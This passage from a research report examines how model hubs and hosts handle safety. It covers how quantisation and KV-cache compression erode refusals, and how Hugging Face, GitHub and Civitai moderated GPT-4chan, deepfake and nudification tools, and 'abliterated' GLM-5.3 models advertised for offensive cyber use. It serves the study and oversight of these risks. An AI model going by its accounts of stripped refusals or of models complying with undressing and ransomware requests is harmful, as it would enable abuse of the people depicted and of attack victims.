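| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The last column uses an AI judge's count of refusals, while the count of problem versions uses a separate refusal score, so the table shows a maximum change of 8.2 points for Q3_K_S although one version lost 13.6 on the refusal score. For one Mistral copy, the judge's count and a simple search for refusal phrases differed by 65 points. The exact sizes of these losses are therefore uncertain, but rescoring with a second AI judge left all ten versions in the problem group.

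Kadadekar found that quantising Llama-3.2-3B with either AWQ or GPTQ cut refusals by more than 20 points, but Kaya found that AWQ made no significant difference and GPTQ slightly reduced compliance. They used different prompts and software, so both may be right about the copies they tested. If so, a label such as "AWQ, 4-bit" is a poor guide to how often a model refuses, and an OpenRouter customer who asks for a given level of quantisation can't be sure how safe the model will be.

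Q4_K_M changed refusals by at most 2.7 points in Kadadekar's tests and had no significant effect in Kaya's. This is reassuring because Hugging Face's bridge to Ollama selects that format by default when it is available. But Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M versions after wider safety checks, and neither researcher tested a model with more than about 7 billion parameters.

### Who could restore the refusals

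The simplest remedy is to use 8 bits instead of 4, but this roughly doubles the size of the file. Otherwise, Kaya recommends comparing each quantised copy with its original. The person who makes the copy is best placed to do this, because one test would serve everyone who downloads it. But running even a few hundred prompts per copy would be expensive for an automated account that converts thousands of models.

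Kadadekar proposes a less demanding way to decide which versions need a full test. Models often begin refusals with the same few phrases, and versions that refused less than before tended to vary these openings more. Among 45 versions, a score based on this pattern flagged all ten problem versions and cleared 23 as low-risk. Kadadekar set the cut-off using the same 45 versions, so it may work less well on others.

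Some methods are meant to preserve refusals during compression, either by adding a safety objective to the rounding or by combining compression with new safety training. Kadadekar cites several but doesn't test them. Whoever quantises the model would have to apply them, or the developer could publish its own compressed version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

For fine-tuned models, *Unforgotten Safety* tests ways to keep a model from forgetting its safety training while it learns a new task. The fine-tuner has to apply these methods, but Han and Takahashi propose a patch that anyone with the weights can attach later. They extract a pattern associated with safe behaviour from the original instruct model and save it as a small file that can be attached to other models in the same family. In the Llama group, the patch raised the safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the average drop in that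 score, with little change in general ability or unnecessary refusals. The trade-offs were sharper for Qwen. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the patch would withstand a determined attacker, who could detach it.

A host could attach such a patch for all its customers, while a hub could only offer it as a download. When many parties modify a model in turn, each might reasonably expect another to apply the patch. Casper and colleagues warn that such chains of modification make it harder to determine who is accountable for harm.

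### What hosts change

A company that hosts a model can change the model or how it runs, and its customers never see the files. *TOPLOC* (2025) lists lower precision, altered weights, a rewritten system message and compression of the KV cache as possible changes. The KV cache stores the model's calculations about the conversation so far, and compressing it saves memory on the host's machines without changing the model file.

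Quantising the KV cache can also break refusals. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found no level of compression that was safe for every model. Refusals began to collapse at 6 bits for a Qwen model, at 4 bits for Mistral-7B and only at 2 bits for the Llama and Gemma models. At 4 bits, 90.3% of the Qwen model's refusal results flipped. Customers might notice this failure, because the model's score for following ordinary instructions had already fallen from 69.5% to 16.8% at 6 bits. Mistral-7B's 15.2% flip rate at 4 bits would be easier to miss.

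*Token Arena* (2026) reports that models such as gpt-oss-120b commonly have 20 or more hosts, and that hosts sometimes don't disclose choices that measurably affect behaviour. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) examined 31 versions of Llama models from nine providers in summer 2024. It compared a sample of each host's answers with a sample from Meta's published weights to test whether both could have come from the same model. On a task using Wikipedia text, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine providers disclosed a change that would affect answers: Fireworks AI reused stored answers to similar requests, and Together.ai quantised its models.

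A difference from the published weights isn't necessarily a fault. *DiFR* (2025) notes that a large difference can come from heavy quantisation or merely from a different chat template. It found that the provider Groq served Llama 3.1 8B at close to its advertised precision. The cause can also be unclear when a model runs on local software. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026), Ollama used a copy of the model from its own registry, so differences between its results and those of other programs could come from the copy or from the software.

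These comparisons can show that a host changed something, but not whether its version of the model refuses more or less. They are even less useful for finding filters, because a Wikipedia passage contains little that a filter would block. The documentation from Mistral and OpenRouter can't show how many hosts filter requests without disclosing it, either.

A more direct test would send the same few hundred harmful prompts to every host and to a copy of the original weights on the tester's machine. The tester should also run an 8-bit copy to see how many results change for no important reason, since the judge's verdict changed for 3–10% of prompts in Kaya's 8-bit tests. A host that refused many more prompts than the original would probably have a filter or a stricter system message. If it refused far fewer, the likely causes would be a change to the weights, the working memory, the chat template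 or the system message.

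## How hubs have decided cases

Most of a hub's safety decisions are about which models it hosts and on what conditions. Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai have made some of these decisions in public. Their discussion pages, takedown notices and old policies show how staff reason when a rule is vague or missing. These records do not show how often staff remove harmful models or make mistakes, because the known cases mostly began with a public argument or a journalist's question, and outsiders have little way to count the models that staff removed quietly.

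### Blocking GPT-4chan without a policy

Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, made GPT-4chan in 2022 by training GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He ran it as an anonymous bot on the same board, where it posted over 30,000 times before he shut it off, according to Gorwa and Veale. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it with one click or try it in a demo.

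A graduate student gave the demo harmless tweets to continue. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Several prominent researchers argued that the model was likely to cause harm and that Kilcher had acted unethically by letting it interact with 4chan's users.

Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on the model's discussion page that Kilcher's experiments were "pretty bad and inappropriate." He offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added clearer warnings about its limits and switched off the demo and one-click deployment to make it harder for people with little technical skill to use. Staff later blocked all access.

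Delangue's conditions would have left the model available to researchers who study toxic speech, and also to anyone able to set up a bot like Kilcher's. The block stopped all of them from getting it through Hugging Face. Either decision was defensible, but Kilcher could not have predicted which one Hugging Face would make, because it had no content policy that covered the case. Delangue said the company was still working on its "ethical review" process.

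### How Hugging Face's rules grew

Hugging Face had the formal power to remove GPT-4chan. The company's first terms of service, dated 31 May 2021, required users' content to be lawful, not misleading and respectful of other people's rights. They also let the company remove anything it had concerns about "at any time, at our sole discretion". The terms set no standard for using that discretion.

Hugging Face wrote its August 2022 content policy after the GPT-4chan dispute. The policy separated "human" content, such as comments, from "technical" content, such as models and datasets. It set fairly clear guidelines for comments. For models, Hugging Face invited public feedback but named no principles by which staff would judge them, so the policy would not have settled the GPT-4chan dispute.

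In June 2023, Hugging Face replaced this division with one list of restricted content for everything on the site. It also described how it would "moderate" other material, for instance by limiting access. In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face says staff consider three things: where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. All three would have counted against GPT-4chan, given its training data, Kilcher's stunt and the 30,000 posts. But Hugging Face doesn't state how much weight each one carries, so staff could decide for or against a model with a troubling origin and a responsible developer.

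Hugging Face also preferred to let users and authors settle disagreements themselves. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* promises open discussion and staff involvement "only when necessary".

The current policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas last captured it in October 2026 and has recorded no changes since its first capture. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps" to reduce the risk that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. This duty applies before anyone complains, and it covers what a model could do as well as what its maker intended. However, it may apply only to Australian users, since ConductAtlas labels the clause as one for them.

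Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories as machine learning advances. ConductAtlas points out that this clause defines no criteria, procedure or notice. Since 2021 the company has described what it forbids in much more detail, but it has kept most of its original discretion.

### Rules about purpose and rules about use

The detailed clauses differ in whether staff must judge a model's purpose, its actual use or what it can produce. The examples in the table come from the current policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* and *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*.

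| Forbidden content | What staff must establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Content "designed to" gain unauthorised access to systems | The maker's purpose | The maker can choose an innocent name and description |
| Sexual content "used for" harassment | What someone did with it | The harassment usually happens elsewhere |
| Content that "attempts to" generate malicious code | What it produces | Many ordinary coding models can produce some |
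| Content "promoting" hate speech | Purpose, use or output, depending on the reading | Staff choose the reading |

Small wording changes can move a rule from one row to another. The 2023 list restricted sexual content "used or created for" harassment, so a model made to harass someone broke the rule before anybody used it. The current clause covers sexual content used for harassment or created without explicit consent. For a model of a real person, the consent part now matters most, because staff can ask whether the person agreed without tracing any abuse.

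The question remains whether a file that can make sexual images is itself "sexual content". *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* (2026), from the AI news site Transformer, argues that it is. Transformer found add-ons for making nude images of politicians and argued that they broke the rule on consent. The add-ons' purpose was unusually easy to establish because their filenames paired them with a model that people mainly use to make pornography.

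The clause on malicious code is similarly ambiguous. A partner company scans models on Hugging Face for malicious code, and users can see the results before they download, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Such a scan protects users from code hidden in the file, but it can't show whether a language model that passes the scan will write ransomware on request. Someone would have to test that by prompting the model.

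### Xi Jinping's singing voice

Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023. Two of the models it removed in 2023 were named "XiJinPing_Singing" and "WinnieThePoohSVC_sovits4". The second name apparently refers to a popular joke about Xi's appearance. Both models presumably let users make recordings of him singing whatever they liked.

The first model relied on free third-party voice-conversion software whose licence prohibited "religious and political activities". Hugging Face's rules at the time forbade content that violated an applicable licence. A Hugging Face co-founder gave the licence violation as a reason for removing one of the models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* (2023). He added that the company's own terms prohibited impersonation without consent.

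404 Media found that the site still hosted models that did essentially the same for Joe Biden, then the US president. The licence might explain the different treatment if the Biden models used different software, but the rule on consent should have applied to both. Hugging Face may have acted on a complaint about one politician and received none about the other.

Hugging Face's public log contained a partly redacted takedown request for "XiJinPing_Singing", dated 22 August 2023. After journalists reported on a draft of Gorwa and Veale's article, Hugging Face revealed more of the request and attributed it to the software's rights holder. The log contained no request for the Winnie-the-Pooh model. Gorwa and Veale couldn't determine whether Chinese officials had applied pressure. China had recently blocked Hugging Face, so the company may have had a motive to please them, but that is weak evidence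 that it did so.

Even if the request was entirely private, the reasoning gives licence writers a lot of power. The author of one component could decide what political satire the largest model hub carries, including satire that is lawful in most countries where people use the hub. Other licences on the site in 2023 had equally awkward terms. The licence for Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi, forbade using it to harm "living beings in any way". Users of Baichuan 2, a Chinese language model, had to obey the laws of the People's Republic of China, and to enforce that term Hugging Face's staff would need to interpret Chinese speech law for users everywhere.

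The current clause on intellectual property refers to the rights of third parties but, unlike the 2023 list, does not explicitly mention licences. This may make little difference in practice, because breaking a licence can also infringe copyright.

GitHub handled a similar request differently in January 2021, when the Beijing Network Industry Association asked it to remove software that imitated Xi's voice. The association cited Chinese law and harm to "national honor and interest". GitHub published the letter and apparently declined to remove the projects worldwide, since Gorwa and Veale could still open many of them from European internet addresses.

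The legal basis of each request helps explain the outcomes. A hub can answer a claim under Chinese law by blocking a project only in China. A licence usually applies everywhere, so once Hugging Face accepted the licence argument, worldwide removal was the natural result.

### GitHub's rules for tools with two uses

GitHub argued with its users about dangerous tools long before AI models became common there. The site hosts Metasploit, a toolkit that security professionals use to break into their clients' systems and report the weaknesses. Metasploit includes EternalBlue, a set of attacks on Windows that criminals used to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world.

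In 2021, GitHub removed a researcher's code demonstrating four flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server. Hacking groups were already exploiting the flaws, but researchers normally publish such code once a fix is available. Microsoft had owned GitHub since 2018, and to many in the security community, GitHub seemed to be adopting a stricter rule when its owner's product was at risk.

GitHub then drafted a policy against tools "in support of ongoing and active attacks". Security researchers objected that this could cover much of their work. After consulting them, GitHub adopted a narrower rule for cases where attackers use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware. The rule let GitHub make automated downloads harder without removing the code.

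Under the final rule, GitHub responds to uses it can observe, such as an attacker fetching malware from GitHub during an attack. A model hub could adopt the same principle but could rarely apply it, because it can't see how people misuse a model after downloading it.

A project's purpose has mattered more in GitHub's decisions about deepfakes. Its best-known face-swapping project, faceswap, carried a notice that it was not for "inappropriate content", though some contributors used anonymous accounts as a precaution. In 2018, GitHub appears to have limited the project to logged-in users, a restriction it dropped the following year. GitHub was much stricter with DeepNude, a program that altered images of women to make them appear naked. After DeepNude's creator withdrew it in 2019, GitHub quickly disabled copies that other people had uploaded.

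Both programs could produce sexual images of someone without consent, but DeepNude had no other purpose. GitHub's written rule at the time did not reflect this distinction well, because it prohibited posting pornographic content and DeepNude's code contained no pictures. Enforcement was also incomplete, since several imitations were still on the site in autumn 2023.

The present rule fits such tools much better. GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* bans projects that are designed for, or in any way encourage, using AI to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or non-consensual intimate images. Staff judge a project in context, including how its makers configured and marketed it. They can therefore act on a DeepNude clone without deciding whether code counts as pornography, and leave a general face-swapping tool alone. A maker who supplies only a general tool and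 doesn't advertise it is still hard to catch.

### Civitai's early rules

Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation. When users suggested in January 2023 that it publish a privacy policy and a form for copyright complaints, its official account replied "solid idea". Staff said that they had copied their terms from an ordinary hosting service and that none of them were lawyers. On a larger forum for Stable Diffusion users, one person complained that Civitai hosted questionable models of girls who looked underage.

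By mid-2023, Civitai's rules prohibited sexual violence, child abuse imagery (including cartoons) and hateful material. They also prohibited sexual or suggestive images of real people, and gave a "conservative high school dress code" as the standard for their clothes.

Most of these rules concerned pictures, which Civitai could check as users uploaded them. An Amazon service scanned each picture for sexual content. If a model was labeled as depicting a real person or a minor, staff also had to review new images made with it. But uploaders chose whether to apply the label, and someone planning to make abusive images had reason to leave it off. Other uploaders used coded names to hide whom or what a model depicted.

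A bigger gap was that users could combine a model of a celebrity with a model for making pornography. Each could comply with Civitai's rules by itself, but together they could produce images that the rules prohibited. In November 2023, Civitai extended its rules to all images that users generated on the site, seemingly even if nobody posted them. The change did not cover images made at home. One user said they had spent an hour downloading every celebrity model on their list of favourites in case Civitai removed them.

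Civitai also used its discretion in ways that had little to do with limiting harm. Its "bounty" system let users reward others for making models of particular people. When the artist SamDoesArts objected to a model that imitated his style, staff emailed him that his complaint had only inspired more such models, that they would stay online and that Civitai would organise a contest. Gorwa and Veale add that the company seemed reluctant to remove users who broke its rules, as opposed to their models and images. Users' complaints about removals show that the 2023 rules had some effect. But Civitai didn't ban models of real people until 2025, after what 404 Media describes as pressure from payment processors.

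### The modified GLM-5.3

The hardest recent case concerns the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the model had produced working attacks on known flaws in web browsers in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

In early October, Hugging Face took down a modified GLM-5.3 from a user called audnai. The model's title described it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that similar models were still available a month later. One was another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same user, who said it refused just 7.5% of harmful requests. Visitors had to accept conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's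 questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

The only published reason for the removal is second-hand. *Download AI models before it's too late* (2026), from the Kazakh news agency Qazinform, cites the cybersecurity publication Hive Security as saying that the model violated Hugging Face's content policy. Hive Security also found no evidence that the removal was connected to Nvidia, the hub's prospective owner.

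The model's title fits the clause against content "designed to" gain unauthorised access. If staff applied that clause, audnai's other GLM-5.3 may have stayed up because its title didn't mention attacks. But that wouldn't explain why a GLM-5.3 version from another account, dealignai, also stayed up. It was described as built for offensive cybersecurity, and its makers said they had tested it by generating working ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes. Staff may have acted on a complaint about the removed model alone, or they may not have got round to the others, and an outsider couldn't tell which.

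Judging a model by its title has some value. A model advertised for attacks is easier for an inexperienced criminal to find, and its uploader has little basis for claiming that the hub misunderstood its purpose. But an uploader can get around such a rule by changing the title.

A ban on all models with their refusals removed would be simpler to apply, because staff could search for tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which more than 6,500 models on the site had in July 2026. But the ban would also remove models that people use for fiction or for defending their own systems, and uploaders could respond by dropping the tags. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops the removal program Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". That is a fair objection to treating every such model as a hacking tool, but not to treating a model that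 way when its maker has advertised it as one. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped establish how abliteration works, said that he felt "a bit torn".

### Warnings, the takedown log and appeals

Hugging Face often warns owners before removing something permanently, at least for apps that users host on its servers. In one notice, *Illegal or restricted content*, the staff member no-mad told an app's owner that a private report had led staff to find forbidden images in the app's gallery. The owner could still open and edit the app. To get it reinstated, they had to delete the images or add safeguards, and then reply to the notice. In another notice with the same title, no-mad told an owner whose users were uploading questionable material that an app's provider is responsible for keeping it legal.

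These decisions are reasonable and their instructions are clear. An app's owner can follow them because the app still runs on Hugging Face's servers, but the author of a downloadable model doesn't have the same control over its users.

Hugging Face keeps a public log of requests from governments and companies, which includes the Xi notice. The log held ten notices in November 2023. It leaves out decisions that staff make on their own initiative, so it can't be used to count removals. To judge how consistently Hugging Face acts, an outsider would need to know how many reports of each kind it receives, how many lead to a removal and how many removals it later reverses. GitHub's log is more useful for studying individual requests because it includes their full text.

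A Hugging Face user who disagrees with a decision can complain to the company's legal team or take the dispute to a certified out-of-court settlement body, according to ConductAtlas. The outside body could matter in a case like that of the Xi models, where a co-founder made the decision and a colleague might hesitate to overrule him.

Copyright disputes have their own procedure. An uploader can send Hugging Face a counter-notice. If it meets the legal requirements, Hugging Face informs the complainant, who has 14 US business days to take legal action. This gives an uploader with a good argument some protection against careless complaints, because the complainant must decide whether the case is worth a lawsuit.

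GitHub's experience suggests that such a right is more useful with legal help. GitHub restored youtube-dl, a video-downloading program, after apparently receiving legal advice that the program did not bypass any protection as the relevant law defines it. Few volunteer developers could have obtained that advice themselves. Gorwa and Veale searched GitHub's notices and found that, between June 2021 and September 2023, it offered to connect the owners of more than forty other projects with legal help before taking their work down. It isn't clear how many accepted. A counter-notice must identify its sender, and an anonymous developer may prefer to lose the project rather than give their name to someone who might sue them.

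## Audits of how far hubs enforce their rules

Researchers and journalists have investigated how much forbidden material hubs miss by searching for models that seem to break the rules, running apps and models from a hub, and reporting models to see whether staff remove them. Most of this work concerns sexual images of real people made without their consent. Hugging Face's rules forbid such images, yet outsiders keep finding tools on the site for making them. The company does scan every upload for malware, which is easier because a scanner can often recognise malicious code without running the model or judging its purpose.

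### Image-editing apps on Hugging Face

Besides models, Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million small apps called Spaces, which let visitors try a model in a web browser. Many Spaces run on Hugging Face's own computers, so the company can shut any of these down for everyone.

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes three tests that the European non-profit AI Forensics ran on these apps and the models behind them. On 25 June 2026, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. They then had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the source code of the nearly 500 apps that produce images or video. About 15 of these apps (3%) checked the image or video before showing it. Most of those used a filter that comes with Stable Diffusion and replaces sexually explicit images with an error message. None of the apps checked the user's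 prompt or uploaded photograph.

An app with no filter in its code may still refuse a request if its model has learned to refuse or if the app passes requests to another company that filters them. Bouchaud and Semenzin also tested nine leading models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. Seven of the nine complied when given an AI-generated picture of a woman and a single plain request to undress her, with no attempt to get around safeguards.

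Bouchaud and Semenzin say they prompted the models, although news reports describe this as a test of nine Spaces. A Space could have blocked a request that its model accepted, but so few Spaces had filters that this would rarely have changed the result. Nine models are too few to represent every image editor on the site, but they show what a visitor who picks one of the top results is likely to get.

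To find out what people ask for, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces as decoys and recorded the requests. The decoys always returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A language model classified 73% of them as sexual, and the researchers checked a sample of its decisions by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83%, or about 650, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests, or 6.7%, targeted a minor.

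Only 3.6% of the requests involved someone recognisable, so rules that protect celebrities would miss most of the people at risk. Bouchaud and Semenzin say they don't know how many of the other pictures showed real people rather than AI-generated ones.

They call 73% a lower bound for such apps because they hadn't advertised theirs for sexual use, but this is doubtful. They recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they can't tell how many people sent the 1,081 submissions. Every request failed, so someone determined to undress a photograph may have reworded the request and tried several times. The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary-looking image editor quickly attracts this kind of use, but it can't show what share of all image editing on Hugging Face is abusive.

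The decoys also raised an ethical problem, because the researchers deceived users and received photographs of people who knew nothing about the experiment. The researchers collected no data about the users, but this did not protect the people in the photographs. The main protections for those people were that the apps never generated anything and that the researchers used a notice to tell users not to submit personal information or content they had no rights to. Bouchaud and Semenzin also worried that publicity would lead more people to the tools. They decided to publish because many people were already using the tools, and they sent Hugging Face the findings beforehand and included some of its feedback.

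### Filtering every request or testing every app

The main source for Hugging Face's public reply is a letter that Senator Maggie Hassan sent to the company two days after the report came out, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). According to the letter, which relies on reporting by *WIRED*, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools use safeguards and said it was working on the problem. The company also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

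A Space can be almost any program, and its input may be text, a photograph or an outline drawn around part of a picture, so one filter could hardly handle them all. But Hugging Face could test the apps instead of inspecting every request. An August update to the web page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that tests whether an app can produce non-consensual sexual images. The researchers used it to find such apps on Hugging Face automatically.

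Hugging Face could run a similar test whenever someone publishes or changes an image-editing app, and require a filter if the app fails. Staff already tell some owners to add safeguards after a complaint, so this would mostly mean acting earlier. An owner might remove the filter after passing, so Hugging Face would have to repeat the test. It would also need a way for owners to contest wrong results.

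Paul Bouchaud, the lead researcher, put the criticism more strongly in IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*: "No safeguards at all are being implemented at a platform level." This fairly describes most of the apps AI Forensics examined, which had no safeguards between a user's request and the resulting picture. It overstates the problem with Hugging Face's moderation as a whole, since staff do remove reported content.

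Hassan asked Hugging Face to say by 20 August how many apps it had identified as capable of making such images and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against. Outsiders could use those two numbers to begin to calculate an enforcement rate. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content online.

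App stores have a similar problem even though Apple and Google review apps before listing them. beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026) summarises a working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand. They could use 109 of them (70%) to make non-consensual nude images, although the apps were marketed as harmless fun. Reviewing apps before listing them therefore does little to prevent this abuse unless the reviewers test for it.

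### Models of real people before Civitai's ban

A model that imitates a particular person is a file that users download and run themselves. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) surveyed Civitai, then the main source of such files, at the end of 2024 and found 34,439 models that uploaders had filed under the site's category for famous people. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times in about two years. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women. Uploaders applied the category loosely. More than 1,000 of the models had a tag that referred to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

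Some of the models' makers said they had used as few as 20 photographs. According to one tutorial, a computer with a powerful graphics card could produce results in 15 minutes. A single deleted model is therefore easy to replace, but most of the supply came from a limited number of people. One account had uploaded 975 models. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one each, so the other half had posted 96% of the total. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning such prolific users as well as deleting their models.

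To compare Civitai with Hugging Face, the researchers searched both sites for models whose names included Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer family of image models. They left out rarely used models and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand.

| | Civitai | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 10,191 | 5,158 |
| Intended to depict an identifiable person | 1,884 (18.5%) | 197 (3.8%) |
| Downloads of those models | 1.48 million in total | 78,000 a month |

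The percentages differ partly because Hawkins and colleagues examined only LoRAs, the usual way to imitate someone, on Civitai, while the Hugging Face sample included other kinds of model. Their search also missed models titled with only the person's name. For ethical reasons they generated no images, so their labels show how uploaders presented the models, not how well the models worked.

Hugging Face had far fewer of these models but a stricter rule, which prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people represented. None of the model cards that Hawkins and colleagues examined mentioned consent, so all 197 models probably broke the rule. Civitai's policy still dealt mainly with pictures, so a model made for sexual images of a real person could stay as long as the pictures advertising it were decent. The rules therefore allowed thousands of models to remain on Civitai,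 and better enforcement would have made little difference.

Civitai was more effective where it had a clear rule and looked for violations. It prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make them. The company said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and removed another 5–10 models a month. This suggests that a hub can keep openly advertised models of this kind off its site, although uploaders who used coded names could have avoided detection by both the company and the researchers.

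### What happened after the ban

In May 2025, Civitai banned models made to recreate real people. Kamachee and colleagues report that the ban followed new regulations and pressure from payment companies, and that a card processor cut the site off. The Oxford Internet Institute said in a press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, that the new policy would remove all of the roughly 35,000 models Hawkins and colleagues had analysed.

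In July, 404 Media reported on 5,000 or more banned models that users had re-uploaded to Hugging Face. The models were still there over a week later, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Transformer's reporter also found a model for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager in the sample pictures. An online search for similar pictures returned photographs of her as a child.

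Transformer sent Hugging Face the address of every model it had reviewed. The company removed some but left others, including a video model of the same actress with a description that referred to a film released when she was 15. It did not ban the few accounts that had uploaded much of the material, and the reporter soon found more such models from the same people. A spokeswoman said that staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and invited people to report it. She didn't answer when asked whether the company was looking for these models itself.

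This was an unusually direct test of enforcement, because Hugging Face had a list of specific files and a rule that clearly covered them. By June 2026, Transformer had found many more tools of this kind on the site, so the removals in 2025 had not led to a thorough search. Researchers could run a larger test by reporting a random sample of rule-breaking models to Hugging Face and recording how long each one stayed up. This would also show whether ordinary users get the same response as journalists.

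When Transformer published its article, almost five months had passed since one model was uploaded to Hugging Face, but only about a week since 404 Media's report. Kamachee and colleagues seem to have misunderstood this when they write that some models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. The upload date also means the model was on Hugging Face before Civitai's ban, so the ban can't explain why it was there.

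### Who could put pressure on the hubs

Researchers and users had criticised Civitai's handling of content depicting real people for years, but the company acted after payment companies became involved. Civitai sells credits that users can spend on the site or give to model makers, so losing card payments threatened its income. A payment company may be able to force a change in a hub's policy even if it cares little about the details.

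This kind of power can protect people whom a hub has ignored, but it is hard to hold to account. Someone whose model is removed can complain to Civitai but has no obvious way to challenge a card processor's view of what the site should host. The ban also covered models with a reasonable purpose. 404 Media mentions two re-uploaded models of Vladimir Putin, which people might have used to mock him, although the vast majority of the models depicted female celebrities.

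Pressure on Hugging Face has come mainly from journalists and public authorities. Digital Watch's *Australia moves to curb nudify tools after eSafety action* reports that the company changed its terms after warnings about models that people had used to generate harmful content involving young Australians. Getting a company to change its terms is easier than getting it to enforce them consistently. When AI Forensics tested the image-editing apps, Hugging Face already had rules against what those apps could do.

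### How much of the problem moved

The re-uploads greatly increased the number of models of real people on Hugging Face, where Hawkins and colleagues had found 197 at the end of 2024. Their search was too narrow for an exact comparison, but that alone is unlikely to explain an increase this large.

Counting the files that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face does not show how many users followed them. On Civitai, visitors could browse models by category, look at sample pictures and generate images on the site. To use the same models from Hugging Face, people had to find them with a separate search tool and run the files themselves. Some former users probably gave up, and others may have saved their favourites before the ban. The best measure of displacement would be downloads of the same models before and after the move, but nobody has published those figures.

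An earlier case involved a base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which disappeared from Hugging Face in August 2024 during a controversy over abusive images in its training data. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model and referred IEEE Spectrum to Runway, the company whose page had hosted it. Civitai kept its copy, along with hundreds of derived models, and said it would act only on evidence of misuse. The model was soon back on Hugging Face, where Hawkins and colleagues recorded over 3 million monthly downloads in a study published the following year. When an uploader withdraws a model that the hub has not banned, someone else can upload it again.

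The same pattern may recur with video models. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open-weight video models by searching Civitai and an archive of its deleted models. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of the search results for sexual models and 41% of those for other models. They asked all ten developers about their safeguards and received one brief reply. Because so much of the sexual material depends on Wan 2.x, an Alibaba decision about training data could affect more of it than a hub's decision about any single add-on.

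In May 2026, the researchers also searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that often appear in the names of models for making non-consensual sexual images. They found more than 29,000 models, mostly on Civitai. This figure counts models with matching names rather than confirmed harmful models. Some of the words are ordinary and could describe a style of picture or an entirely fictional adult, and the Hugging Face search covered image and video generators in general, including ones with no sexual purpose. The total may also count some models twice, if their names matched more than one word.

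Nobody ran the 29,000 models or checked whether they depicted real people. The search must also have missed models with innocent or coded names, so the true number could be higher or lower. A useful next step would be to examine a few hundred randomly chosen results by hand and estimate what share breaks each hub's rules. Kamachee and colleagues say only that the platforms may host a substantial number of such models, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

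### Why malware is easier to find

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) found that Hugging Face scans every uploaded file with an antivirus program rather than waiting for complaints about malware. It also looks for suspicious components in pickle files, an older format that can contain program code as well as weights, and for passwords that uploaders have published by accident. Two outside security companies scan models too.

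Other hubs do less, or at least disclose less. Kaggle, a site for data scientists, did not publicly document any malware scanning of users' models. It relied mainly on running them in isolated online workspaces, which can't protect someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer. PyTorch Hub is a tool for loading models from GitHub and doesn't store them itself, so its operators have no uploads to scan.

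Scanning is imperfect. Digregorio and colleagues discovered six previously unknown flaws that could let a model file run an attacker's code on a user's computer. Some affected settings that software makers had presented as safe, and in a survey, such labels strongly influenced whether practitioners felt secure. A newer file format or a "safe" setting reduces the risk of opening a model but doesn't eliminate it.

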